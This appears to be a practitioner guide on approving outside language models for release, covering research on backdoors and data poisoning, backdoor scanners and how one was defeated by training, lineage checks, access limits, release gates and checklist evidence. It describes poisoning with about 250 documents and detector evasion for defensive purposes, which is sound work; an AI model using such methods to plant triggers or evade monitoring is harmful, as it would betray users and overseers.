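A trigger also doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was split into pieces spread across a conversation. In another kind of attack, the trigger is a subject. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. The strongest versions did so in 55% to 100% of relevant answers, depending on the model. A team could catch such a backdoor with ordinary tests if it thought of the right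 subject, so the retailer should ask the model about its own name, its main brands and its competitors.

### How little poisoned data it takes

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model without the publisher's knowledge by putting poisoned documents where the publisher will collect them as training data. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model.

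Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish.

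The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size tested learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The backdoor barely affected the model's scores on standard benchmarks, so a good benchmark score is no evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

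Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and planting more complex ones may take more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. But Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor, so a team cannot rely on its own fine-tuning to remove one.

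### What backdoor detectors can find

Microsoft released research on a scanner for open-weight language models in February 2026. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models with backdoors often memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner uses this to narrow the search for a trigger:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. A backdoored model often repeats its poisoned examples, including the trigger.
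2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It adds each piece to ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. For example, the answer may become much more predictable.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious pieces and flags the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor.

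Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 trained to repeat a fixed sentence and five of the six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the sample is so small that the exact version of the 3/*n* calculation gives an upper bound of 21% on the false alarm rate.

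The scanner assumes a fixed trigger that the model learned in fine-tuning, so the test results do not cover backdoors planted earlier, like most of those in the 250-document study. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests that such backdoors may use a model's normal internal machinery, which would make them harder to detect with any tool that looks for anomalies. The scanner may also struggle when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested only the sampling step, on a model whose backdoor reacted to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and just one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

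Hughes and colleagues tested ways to find a backdoor's trigger when the tester already knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests. They built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The most successful method added about 24,000 candidate strings to test prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves, which a real tester could not do. Methods that had to construct the trigger without a list never found it.

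Many harmless strings also scored highly. One model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe changed its answer for 97% of the random strings. A model this easy to manipulate is a poor choice even without a backdoor. Some backdoors also shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by up to 10 points. These shifts are relative to matching clean models, which a team with a downloaded model usually lacks.

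Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of its base model, without running the suspect model, and looks for tokens to which fine-tuning made it unusually sensitive. It needs a trusted copy of the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions to show what normal changes look like. On two small models, it correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. In a separate test, it flagged none of six clean models.

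Khilar then tried to defeat the method by training models to keep the revealing score low. The method found the trigger in none of the eight models tested, and the backdoors still worked every time. The method may also fail on large models. Khilar quotes the TrojAI research programme's conclusion that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) presents a scanner that combines weight analysis, trigger searches and output tests. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so a team can learn almost nothing from a "suspicious" result.

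| Source | Model sizes (parameters) | Backdoors found | False alarms | What the method needs or assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 270 million to 14 billion | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 clean models | The weights, and a fixed trigger learned in fine-tuning |
| Hughes and colleagues | 1 billion to 70 billion | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many harmless strings scored highly | A known behaviour, and a list that includes the trigger |
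| Khilar | About 360 million | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models | A trusted base model, about five clean fine-tuned versions, and an attacker who does not know the method |
| Tanveer | 124 million to 31.3 billion across the whole study | 4 of 5 | 17 of 17 clean models "suspicious", none "backdoored" | The weights, with a trusted base model optional |

These studies mostly tested backdoors the researchers had planted themselves, and real attackers may be more careful. Khilar also summarises mathematical proofs that an attacker who builds the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any practical test in some kinds of network. The proofs do not cover attackers who can only poison the training data, whose backdoors may be easier to find.

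A backdoor detector is worth running on a downloaded model intended for a high-tier use, because finding a working trigger is strong evidence against the model. If the detector finds nothing, that rules out little beyond the kind of backdoor it was built to find.

### Checking a model's claimed lineage

A publisher may claim that its model is a fine-tuned copy of a well-known one. A data scientist can check this claim with Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, a free tool released in April 2026 that scores the similarity of two downloaded models from 0 to 1. The tool can also compare one model with a database of about 150 base models.

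The kit first compares the models' configurations. If these do not show whether the models are related, it compares the weights in five ways. One measures how the model's internal representations of tokens relate to each other, a pattern that survives fine-tuning. Another compares the weight values directly. These values should have almost no correlation if the two models come from separate training runs. The tokeniser does not count towards the score, because unrelated models often share one.

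Cisco tested its model lineage toolkit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, using a score of 0.70 as the threshold for a match. The toolkit classified 107 of the 111 pairs correctly, including every ordinary fine-tuned or quantised copy. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that 98.1% of the toolkit's matches were correct and that it found 94.6% of the related pairs, which implies three missed relationships and one false match. Cisco attributes the errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to four.

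The kit may report a match only because the configurations are identical. An impostor can copy a configuration file, so the data scientist should also save the weight scores.

A high weight score is good evidence of shared ancestry, but it is not proof under Cisco's own standard. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Models don't have passports* that the standard requires official documentation of the parent model, verification of the parent's saved weights, or an authoritative outside analysis. They tested the kit on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which descend from Qwen. For 22 models with documented Qwen ancestry, Qwen models made up 20.9% of the most similar models in Cisco's catalogue, compared with 12% of the whole catalogue. For six models built on Llama, none of the most similar models were Qwen models.

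A model can match its parent and still be unsafe. If someone fine-tunes a genuine Qwen model to add a backdoor, the result is still descended from Qwen and should match it. A match also does not prove that a model has inherited its parent's flaws, but it gives the team a reason to test for them. A low match score can be more useful, because it may expose a false claim about where the model came from.

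### Limiting access when doubt remains

No available test can rule out every backdoor in a downloaded model. Customers of a hosted model have even fewer tests available, because Microsoft's scanner and Cisco's kit both need the weights. The team can still limit the damage from a backdoor by restricting what the model can access, which works whatever the trigger is.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studies backdoored agents that use their tools to send data out. It notes that researchers have moved from odd strings to triggers that blend into normal requests, so a filter for strange text is a weak defence. For the retailer, stronger limits would be:

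- The application gives the model only the order that the current customer has proved is theirs, and the model cannot search other records.
- The model cannot open web addresses or send emails, and a firewall blocks outgoing connections from the machine it runs on.
- The refund tool can pay only the original card, and a person approves every refund above a small amount.
- Returns staff read and send every draft.

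The application has to enforce these limits outside the model, because a backdoored model could ignore an instruction in its prompt. The security tester then checks each limit by sending a forbidden request directly to the tool.

Human approval works best when mistakes are obvious. Staff who handle returns would notice gibberish, but a developer could easily miss one insecure line in 200 lines of generated code. If the product can't work within these limits, the product manager should choose another model or a less risky use.

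### The behaviour checklist

The owner in this table is the person accountable for the check, and the role table lists the approvers.

| Item | Owner | Required evidence | Stop condition | Limit if doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a pass? | Product manager | Dated criteria, with a number for each kind of failure | Someone loosened the criteria after seeing the results | No real users until the criteria are settled |
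| Can someone repeat the tests? | Lead developer | The harness, with saved prompts, settings and full answers | A second run gives very different results that nobody can explain | Test data only |
| Is this the version users will get? | Lead developer | Hashes of the weights, adapter and template, plus the compression type, or the exact name of a hosted model | Any part differs from the production settings | Test data only |
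| Does it handle ordinary tasks? | Product manager | Number of independent tests, number of failures and the 95% upper bound | The upper bound is above the agreed failure rate | A person checks every answer |
| Does it resist misuse and hidden instructions? | Security lead | Every attack tried, including those that worked | A serious attack works and no limit outside the model contains it | No input from strangers, or no tools |
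| Does it keep data private? | Security lead | A search for the planted strings in all answers and tool calls | Any planted string reaches the wrong person | Only the current customer's data, with no outgoing connections |
| Does it use tools correctly? | Security lead | A log of every tool call | The model takes an action outside its approved list | Read-only tools, or a person's approval for each action |
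| Did anyone look for a backdoor? | Security lead | The detector's results and assumptions, or the reason for not using one | A candidate trigger changes the model's behaviour and nobody can explain why | No secrets, no outgoing connections and no unsupervised actions |
| Does the claimed lineage hold up? | Product manager | Weight scores against the official base model, with the publisher's documentation | The scores contradict the publisher's claim | Low-tier uses only, until the publisher explains the difference |
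| Do the access limits work? | Security lead | A failed attempt to break each limit | The model can get round a limit, or nobody has tested it | Access stays off until the limit passes its test |

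## Fitting the checklists into the release process

The product, developer, security and behaviour checklists contain 48 items. If a team leaves them all until launch week, it will find problems when they are hardest to fix. Release gates spread the items out from request to production, and a model cannot pass a gate until the required evidence exists.

### From request to production

| Stage | Who acts | Evidence needed to leave the stage | Who may stop the model |
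|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Product manager | Description of the use, risk tier, publisher check and the lawyer's written answer | Security lead or lawyer |
| Quarantine | Developer | Full commit identifier, and every file's hash and format | Security engineer |
| Checks | Security engineer, data scientist and security tester | Scan results, logs of the isolated run, and behaviour results for the exact package | Security engineer, or the reviewer outside the project |
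| Registry | Lead developer | One entry that links to all the evidence so far, with the status "candidate" | Security engineer, or the script that checks the entry |
| Staging | Developer | Tests through the finished application, failed attempts to break the access limits, and a timed rollback | Lead developer or security lead |
| Approval | Product manager and security lead | "Yes" to the three approval questions, and an owner and expiry date for every exception | Either of them |
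| Release | Release pipeline | A match between the files in production and an "approved" entry | The pipeline, or the engineer on call |
| Monitoring | Product manager and security engineer | Alerts, incident reports and the next retest date | Anyone on call |

Staging is a copy of the production system with no real customers. A hosted model skips quarantine and the file scans, but it still needs a registry entry, behaviour tests and an approval.

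The checks that can rule out a model fastest come first. A lawyer can reject a licence in an hour, while behaviour tests take days. Anyone with the authority to block a model's release must be able to do so without permission from the people who want to launch it.

### The internal registry

The internal store holds the model's files, and the registry records the organisation's decisions about them. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, Google records each model's name, version identifier, dates, format, location, size, owner, schema, documentation and SHA-256 hash. Each version has its own permanent identifier that Google's loading libraries can use, so staff can trace a job back to the exact model it loaded.

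A team that adopts outside models needs a few more fields: the approved uses, the risk tier, links to the evidence, any exceptions, an expiry date and the version to return to if something goes wrong. Approval covers a model for a particular use, so a model approved to draft emails is not automatically approved to issue refunds.

Each entry should describe the whole package, including the weights, chat template, adapter, container image and settings. The developer lists every part with its hash, then hashes the list to get one short value that changes if any part changes.

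An attacker who can edit the registry can bypass the other checks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends limiting people and programs to the model registry access they need, and monitoring every change to a model there. A sensible minimum is to require at least two people to change an entry to "approved".

### What a pipeline can enforce

A release pipeline is the set of scripts that builds, tests and deploys software. It can enforce any check with a definite right answer.

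| Item | What the pipeline checks | What a person still judges |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The settings contain a full commit identifier that matches the registry | Whether a newer commit fixes something important |
| Hash | Every file matches the approved list | Whether the original comparison hash came from an independent source |
| Format | Every file is of an allowed type | Whether to grant an exception for a pickle |
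| Scan | Every file has a result and no alarm is open | Whether the explanation for a closed alarm is convincing |
| Bill of materials | The list exists and matches the released image | Whether an "unknown" entry matters for this use |

A person has to decide whether the publisher is trustworthy, whether the model suits its purpose, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For these three decisions, the pipeline can confirm only that a named person recorded an answer.

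The rule below blocks any model that is not in the registry. It is written in the language of Open Policy Agent, a free program that allows or blocks deployments according to set rules.

```
package release

default allow := false

allow if {
    entry := data.registry[input.package_hash]
    entry.status == "approved"
    input.use in entry.approved_uses
    time.now_ns() < time.parse_rfc3339_ns(entry.expires)
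}
```

The answer is "no" unless all four lines in the brackets succeed. The first looks for the package's hash in the registry and fails if there is no entry. The other three check that the entry is approved, that the approval covers this use, and that it has not expired.

The deployment system must calculate the hash for the rule from the files it is about to load, because a hash that a developer types into a form might not match those files. The rule should also run whenever the production system starts a program, because an administrator could bypass the build pipeline by deploying a model by hand. Google's production system, for example, runs only authorised programs, and no single person can change one without approval.

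If an approval expires after a service has started, the service will keep running unless a daily job applies the rule again to everything in production.

For hosted models, the organisation can send all requests through one internal gateway that holds the vendor's key. The gateway compares the exact model name with the registry.

### What published processes recommend

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and six partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published early official guidance on much of this path in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). They advise organisations to inspect imported models in a secure development zone before considering them for deployment, and to scan them with approved tools. They also recommend hiring outside experts to attack a system that is ready to deploy, and recording who accepts the risk when a supplier falls short of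 the organisation's standards.

The agencies' guidance is for organisations that run externally sourced models on their own premises or in a private cloud. It does not cover organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others, so a team that calls a hosted model needs other guidance. It also does not specify who may stop a release.

The joint supply-chain guidance of March 2026 extends this advice and, according to TechInformed, refers readers to the 2024 document. Besides quarantining outside data, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend validating a model when the team retrieves it, monitoring its performance afterwards, and preparing an incident plan for the AI supply chain.

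*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) adds AI advice to the SSDF, NIST's general framework for secure software. It gives high priority to verifying the integrity, provenance and security of an acquired model, its adapters and its configuration before use. It also suggests requiring a person's approval for security checks above a chosen risk threshold and recording why the team selected the model.

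NIST describes the profile as "not a checklist to follow" and leaves deployment and operation out of its scope. A team can therefore use it to set early release gates, but not to plan monitoring. President Biden's executive order on AI commissioned the profile. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST still listed the profile as final in April 2026.

The general framework has changed more. NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* is a draft from December 2025. Its examples include gates that verify compliance, an exception process with periodic reviews, and a leader accountable for releasing software to production. NIST planned to finish it by 31 March 2026, but its *Secure Software Development Framework* page still listed version 1.1 as final in mid-April. Anyone who cites version 1.2 in a contract should check whether they are citing the draft.

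NIST is also adapting its main catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including assistants built on language models. In October 2026, NIST had published only a concept paper and one outline, for predictive AI, under the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. People may still need to search for the project by its earlier name, "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems".

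Chaudhuri and colleagues describe how Google reviews open models when a new application awaits launch approval and when someone wants to bring a library that uses a model into the company's code. They treat the model's publisher as untrusted. They also want automated policies to reject unsuitable models before the launch review, because by then a team has already paid for training and testing.

Their paper says little about how the launch reviews work, so it is a precedent for requiring them but poor evidence of their results. Some of its plans for outside models have since become usable tools. For example, the signing library it describes grew into OpenSSF's model-signing tool.

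Google tightened its controls in small steps over several years. Another organisation could first only log what the policy rule would refuse, then enforce the rule for new models, and finally enforce it for everything already running.

### A worked case

In this invented case, an online retailer wants an assistant that drafts replies to emails about returns. It chooses Support-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters published by Example Labs. The table shows selected entries from October 2026.

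| Date | Who | Entry | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Oct | Product manager | Returns staff receive a draft, edit it and send it. Medium tier, because the emails contain personal data | Pass | 2 |
| 6 Oct | Product manager | Example Labs' own website links to the hub account. Training data is undisclosed, so the security lead requires a machine with no outgoing connections | Pass | 2 |
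| 7 Oct | Lawyer | The licences of the model and its base both permit this use | Pass | 1 |
| 8 Oct | Developer | Commit 7c41e0…, 12 files, 16 GB in safetensors, no custom code, no signature | Pass | 5 |
| 9 Oct | Security engineer | Two scanners read all 12 files without an alarm. The chat template contains nothing unexplained. The isolated run made no connection attempts | Pass | 6 |
| 15 Oct | Data scientist | 3 of 1,000 drafts misstated the returns policy. The 95% upper bound is 0.8%, and the limit is 1% | Pass | 18 |
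| 15 Oct | Security tester | 6 of 40 hidden instructions changed a draft, but none exposed another customer's data | Pass, because staff read every draft | 8 |
| 16 Oct | Security engineer | The server's container image has a serious known flaw in a library that decodes pictures | **Fail** | 2 |
| 19 Oct | Security lead | Exception until 20 November | Granted | 1 |
| 20 Oct | Outside reviewer, product manager and security lead | All test results read, and "yes" to the three approval questions | Approved | 3 |

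The makers of the server software have promised a corrected image for November. The lead developer asks to launch before then, and the security lead agrees on these terms:

- **Rule not met:** the production image must have no serious known flaw.
- **Why the risk is acceptable:** an attacker would have to send a picture, and the assistant handles only text.
- **Extra control:** the application removes all attachments. The security tester has confirmed this by emailing a picture to the staging system.
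- **Owner:** the lead developer.
- **Expiry:** 20 November 2026. After that date the pipeline refuses to start the service, and staff write replies by hand.

The final decision is "Approved for drafting replies to returns emails, for returns staff only, until 20 January 2027." Five staff start using the assistant on 21 October, and the rest follow a week later. Since there is no earlier version, a rollback means switching the drafts off, which took four minutes in staging.

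The process took 13 working days but only 48 hours of work. Most of the delay came from people waiting for one another. The developer could have downloaded the model while the lawyer was still reading the licence, which would have saved a day but risked wasting five hours if the licence was unsuitable.

The corrected image arrives on 12 November. The developer deploys it after a new scan, an isolated run and a sample of the behaviour tests, and the security lead closes the exception.

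### When the publisher changes the chat template

On 16 November, Example Labs uploads a new commit that changes only the chat template. The retailer's service does not change, because it loads its files from the internal store. The product manager wants the update because, according to the release notes, it handles long conversations better. The developer downloads the new commit into quarantine and finds that 11 of the 12 hashes are unchanged.

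| Check | Repeat it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commit, file list and hashes | Yes | They show exactly what changed |
| Publisher's account | Briefly | An unexpected upload could mean that someone has hijacked the account |
| Licence | Only if its text has changed | The use is the same |
| Scans of the weights, and claimed lineage | No | The weight files are identical |
| Comparison of the template | Yes, line by line | An attacker can put a backdoor in a template |
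| Isolated run | Yes | The template is a program that runs on every request |
| All behaviour tests | Yes | The template changes the text that the model receives |
| Packages and container image | No | Neither has changed |
| Access limits | One quick test | The application still enforces them, but a mistake would be serious |
| Registry entry and approval | Yes | The package has a new hash |

With the new template, 9 of 1,000 drafts (0.9%) misstate the returns policy. The 95% upper bound on that rate is about 1.6%, which is above the 1% limit, so the update fails and the retailer keeps the old commit.

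The NSA and its partners advise teams to evaluate a new version of a model fully for accuracy, performance and security before deploying it. The retailer's shorter list is safe only because the hashes prove that the weights are the same. A new template changes the hash of an entire GGUF file, so the developer would have to hash the weight tables separately or repeat every check.

### Other reasons to approve a model again

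| Trigger | Who should notice | Minimum to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, adapter or compression | Developer | File checks, scans and all behaviour tests |
| New loading library, server or container image | Developer | Dependency checks, isolated run and a sample of behaviour tests |
| New system instructions | Developer | All behaviour tests |
| New data source, tool or group of users | Product manager | Risk tier, licence, access limits and all behaviour tests |
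| Change to a hosted model | Product manager, from the vendor's notices or daily tests | All behaviour tests, and the vendor's terms |
| New owner of the hub account, or an attack on the publisher | Security engineer | Publisher check, and a comparison with the stored hashes |
| Expiry date | Registry's automatic reminder | Known incidents, licence and a sample of behaviour tests |

Changes to hosted models are the hardest to notice, since the model's name may stay the same. NIST's draft SSDF says software producers should preferably let customers control updates. A customer can ask for this in the contract, but still needs a way to detect unannounced changes.

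One way is to test a small sample every day. Suppose a hosted model normally fails 4% of the retailer's test emails. Each morning the harness draws 200 emails at random from a large pool and raises an alarm if 17 or more fail. On average about eight would fail, and a false alarm would occur about once a year. If the failure rate doubled to 8%, the chance of an alarm would be 43% on the first day and about 82% within three days. Small changes would take much longer to detect, and the tests might never trigger a backdoor.

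Even a model that never changes needs retesting, because attackers find new methods. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on Kurt Gödel's logic, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. Teams can set the retesting interval by risk tier, perhaps three months for high-tier uses and a year for low-tier ones.

### Rollback and urgent releases

A rollback returns the service to an earlier approved version. It has to restore the whole package, since nobody has tested old weights with a new template. NSA and its partners recommend automating rollbacks, with a person available to intervene. They also advise keeping encrypted copies of every release in a tamper-proof place, with the hashes or encryption keys in a separate vault.

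Before a rollback, someone must check that the earlier version is still safe. If the team replaced it because of a security flaw, going back would restore the flaw. The registry should mark such versions "blocked" so that the policy rule rejects them even in an emergency. If the newer version contained malware, the security team also has to replace any exposed passwords.

A customer can roll back a hosted model only while the vendor still offers the earlier version. NIST suggests being ready to stop using a model at any time and continue the work by other means. For the retailer, that means keeping reply templates that staff can use without the assistant.

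The team should decide in advance what would trigger a rollback, such as any leak of another customer's details. Otherwise, people will argue about whether the problem is serious while it continues.

Urgent releases need their own written rule, or people will invent one under pressure. Most are security fixes to a loading library or server, with no change to the model. The automatic checks take minutes, so they always run. The developer and security engineer can agree to postpone the full behaviour tests for up to three working days if a sample of them passes. The registry entry expires at the end of that time.

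An urgent request for a new model deserves more suspicion than a routine one. The product manager should first ask what would happen if the company switched the feature off until the normal checks were complete.

### How people get round the gates

Most people who bypass a gate are trying to finish their work. The common routes are predictable:

- **A personal account.** A developer calls a hosted model with their own key, so the gateway never sees the request. The security team can block direct connections to known vendors from company machines and look for such charges in expense claims.
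- **A model inside something else.** A container image or software package can include model files that nobody requested. The image scan should list large files and common model formats as well as packages.
- **A borrowed approval.** A second team uses an approved model for a riskier purpose. The policy rule catches this only if the application declares its true use, so someone should compare the declared use with the application's permissions.
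- **A temporary test.** A prototype gains real users without a release. Prototypes should have no access to production data, and their machines should have an automatic shutdown date.
- **An exception that never ends.** The owner renews it each month without reading it. A second renewal should need approval from someone more senior, with a date for fixing the cause.
- **A convenient risk tier.** The product manager describes the use as low-risk to avoid tests. The security lead can re-score a random sample of requests without seeing the original tier.

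If many people use the same route around the gate, the gate may be too slow. A list of models that staff can use immediately for common low-tier tasks would make them much less tempted to bypass it.

### A version for a team of five

A team of five can keep its registry in one file beside its code and use the hosting service's settings to require a second person's approval for every change. Three gates are enough:

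1. **Before download.** One person writes two sentences about the use and its worst plausible failure, confirms the publisher from its own website, and saves the licence. A different person agrees.
2. **Before release.** A script checks the commit, hashes, file formats, scan results and lock file. One person runs the model in a temporary virtual machine without passwords and tests it on 300 realistic examples. If none fails, the 95% upper bound is 1%. Someone else reads the failures and confirms what the model can access.
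3. **After release.** A calendar reminder prompts a retest every three months. The whole team knows how to switch the model off.

The team should avoid pickle files and custom code altogether, since it may have nobody who can assess them. It should also refuse high-tier uses unless it can pay for an outside review. The registry entry needs only six fields: model and commit, package hash, approved use, owner, approver and expiry date.

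### Measuring whether the gates work

A count of completed checklists shows only that people filled them in. These measures are more informative:

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Models running in production without a valid registry entry | Any number above zero | The search may miss models inside other software |
| Planted test files that the gates stop | Any planted file reaches staging | Staff may recognise the files, or the files may be too easy to catch |
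| Working days from request to decision | The slowest tenth of requests take twice as long as before | Decisions also become faster when people stop reading the evidence |
| Exceptions past their expiry date | Any that are still in use | Owners can keep renewing them |
| Time to roll back in a practice run | Longer than the business can tolerate | A planned practice is easier than a real emergency |
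| Problems found after release that a gate should have caught | The same kind of problem appears twice | The number also falls when nobody looks |

The planted files should be harmless, such as a pickle that tries to write a line to a log, or a model with one altered hash. The security lead can submit one every few months without telling the people who run the checks. A planted file that gets through shows which gate failed.

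The last measure resembles the "vulnerability escape rate", which counts the flaws that people find only once software is live. This rate can fall because preventive tools are working, but it also falls when a company releases fewer models or stops investigating complaints. An expert quoted by the security company ReversingLabs therefore goes too far in saying that a falling rate proves the tools are working. A team should report the measure alongside the number of releases and the hours spent looking for problems.

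## Whether checklists change what teams do

A company can measure whether its own gates work, but a team that has not yet adopted a checklist needs evidence from elsewhere. Nobody appears to have published a trial of role-based checklists for externally sourced models. The closest evidence comes from a study of how developers use risky models today and from research on checklists in code review, AI fairness and surgery.

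### How developers use flagged models

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public GitHub code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database listed as vulnerable in January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%), in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories.

The model named most often was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The second, which classifies text as positive or negative, was mentioned 594 times in 449 repositories. People had also used it in 82 web applications on Hugging Face and fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to safetensors. Someone who uses one of these fine-tuned models may never see a warning on the original model's page.

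To see how developers load flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test code. They turned each file into a graph that traces where the model's name goes and which commands use it. A program then searched the graphs for recurring patterns and found 195, which fall into four groups:

- The code passes the name straight to a loading command.
- The code stores the name in a variable and loads the model later.
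- The code hands the name to another function, which loads the model.
- The code loads the model only if some condition holds.

None of the 195 patterns checked the model's integrity or provenance, not even those in the last group, where a security check would most naturally appear. The conditions in that group covered only practical matters, such as which model to load or whether the machine already had a copy.

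The researchers also found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger that model's weakness. Unsafe file formats such as pickle accounted for 533 of these. In 261 of the 533, the developer had left out an available safeguard or turned it off, which a checklist item about loader settings could catch. The other 272 used commands that the researchers classed as having no such safeguard, so the developer would need a different command or a different model.

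These figures do not measure how many projects are in danger. Manual inspection of 21 "unsafe" files on Hugging Face showed that a flagged model may be harmless, and a mention of a model in code does not prove that anyone runs the model. Some of the 261 places may also be safe with a current version of PyTorch, which restricts pickle files by default.

Public code also doesn't show checks that people make elsewhere, such as by hand or on a company's internal mirror. The method could miss some checks even in the code itself, because it looks for common patterns and discards most text strings, probably including any pinned commit identifier. The study is therefore good evidence that developers seldom build integrity checks into public loading code, but weak evidence about what companies do before a release.

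### What a reminder does, and what a checklist adds

The most relevant experiment on security checklists concerns code review, in which one developer reads another's changes before they go live. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review 160 lines of Java online. The researchers had planted two faults. The program wrote users' passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break.

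The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. One group received no security instructions, and another was asked to look for security faults. The other two were asked to do the same with a checklist. One of them received a 22-item list adapted from a standard guide, and the other received a seven-item list that covered only points relevant to this code.

| What the reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
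|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| A request to look for security faults | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The request and a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The request and a tailored seven-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The request alone made a large difference. Braz and colleagues describe reviewers who received it, with or without a checklist, as eight times more likely to find a fault. That figure is a ratio of odds, but the share of reviewers who found the MD5 fault only roughly tripled.

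Neither checklist clearly improved results further, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful improvement. Reviewers given the tailored list were seven percentage points more likely to find MD5 than those given only the request, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 points worse to 28 points better. The researchers had calculated the sample size needed to test the request, but not the size needed to test the checklists.

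Reviewers' explanations suggest why a checklist might add little. Many who missed the use of MD5 said they did not know enough to recognise it as a problem. One had considered the algorithm and decided it was a good choice. A checklist can remind such a reviewer to look at the algorithm, but they will still give the wrong answer. Similarly, a reviewer can easily answer "Is there custom code?" from a list of files, but needs skill to judge whether that code is safe.

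Other evidence on checklists is more favourable but less reliable. Braz and colleagues cite a study in which outside security testers were 2.92 times more likely to find a new flaw if the developers had not followed a security checklist. Teams that follow checklists may be more careful in other ways, so the checklist may not explain the difference.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes an experiment on 400 web applications written by two AI coding tools. Adding a security instruction to the prompt reduced the number of reported security problems by about a third. But the tools also chose packages to provide the security features, and some of those packages contained vulnerabilities. A team that checked only the generated code would have missed them. The same could happen with a checklist if a team satisfies an item by adding software that nobody checks.

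Tailoring a checklist by hand takes time, and software could do some of it. *AppSec Core* (2026) describes a system that chooses security requirements based on which files a developer has changed. In its worked example, a developer adds an outside JavaScript package to a web service, and the system selects 13 requirements on dependencies, including pinned versions and formal approval. Four of the 13 concern AI models and their providers, although nothing in the example suggests that the package contains a model, so a tailored list may still include irrelevant items. The example does not test whether developers catch more problems with the shorter list.

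### What practitioners want from a checklist

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They held 14 interviews, drafted a checklist for finding unfair behaviour in AI systems, and revised it after two rounds of workshops. Their work is evidence about what helps or hinders adoption, because they did not test whether the finished checklist made any system fairer.

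Most of the companies had no formal process for fairness. People noticed problems by chance, and whoever raised one risked a reputation for slowing everyone down. One participant complained that "there's no checkpoint where someone's supposed to say something". Participants hoped a checklist would make it normal to raise a concern. A developer who objects to a model a week before launch is in a similar position, and a written stop condition makes the objection less personal.

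Participants also worried that teams would complete the items superficially or treat fairness as a matter of compliance. One expected numerical targets to be easy to game. Another recalled software teams that had completed a security checklist and wrongly assumed they were safe. Madaio and colleagues responded by writing items that prompt discussion and leaving out pass marks.

Model approval needs a different balance of fixed checks and open questions. A file's hash either matches or does not, so discussing it adds nothing, and behaviour tests also need pass marks. Open questions suit judgements that can't be settled by measurement, such as what the worst plausible failure would be.

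The practitioners wanted the items to fit moments when their teams already paused. They said that when a deadline approaches, people first drop work outside the official process. Madaio, Chen and colleagues later studied how practitioners adapt such a checklist to their own work in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, because general-purpose resources can be too vague to use.

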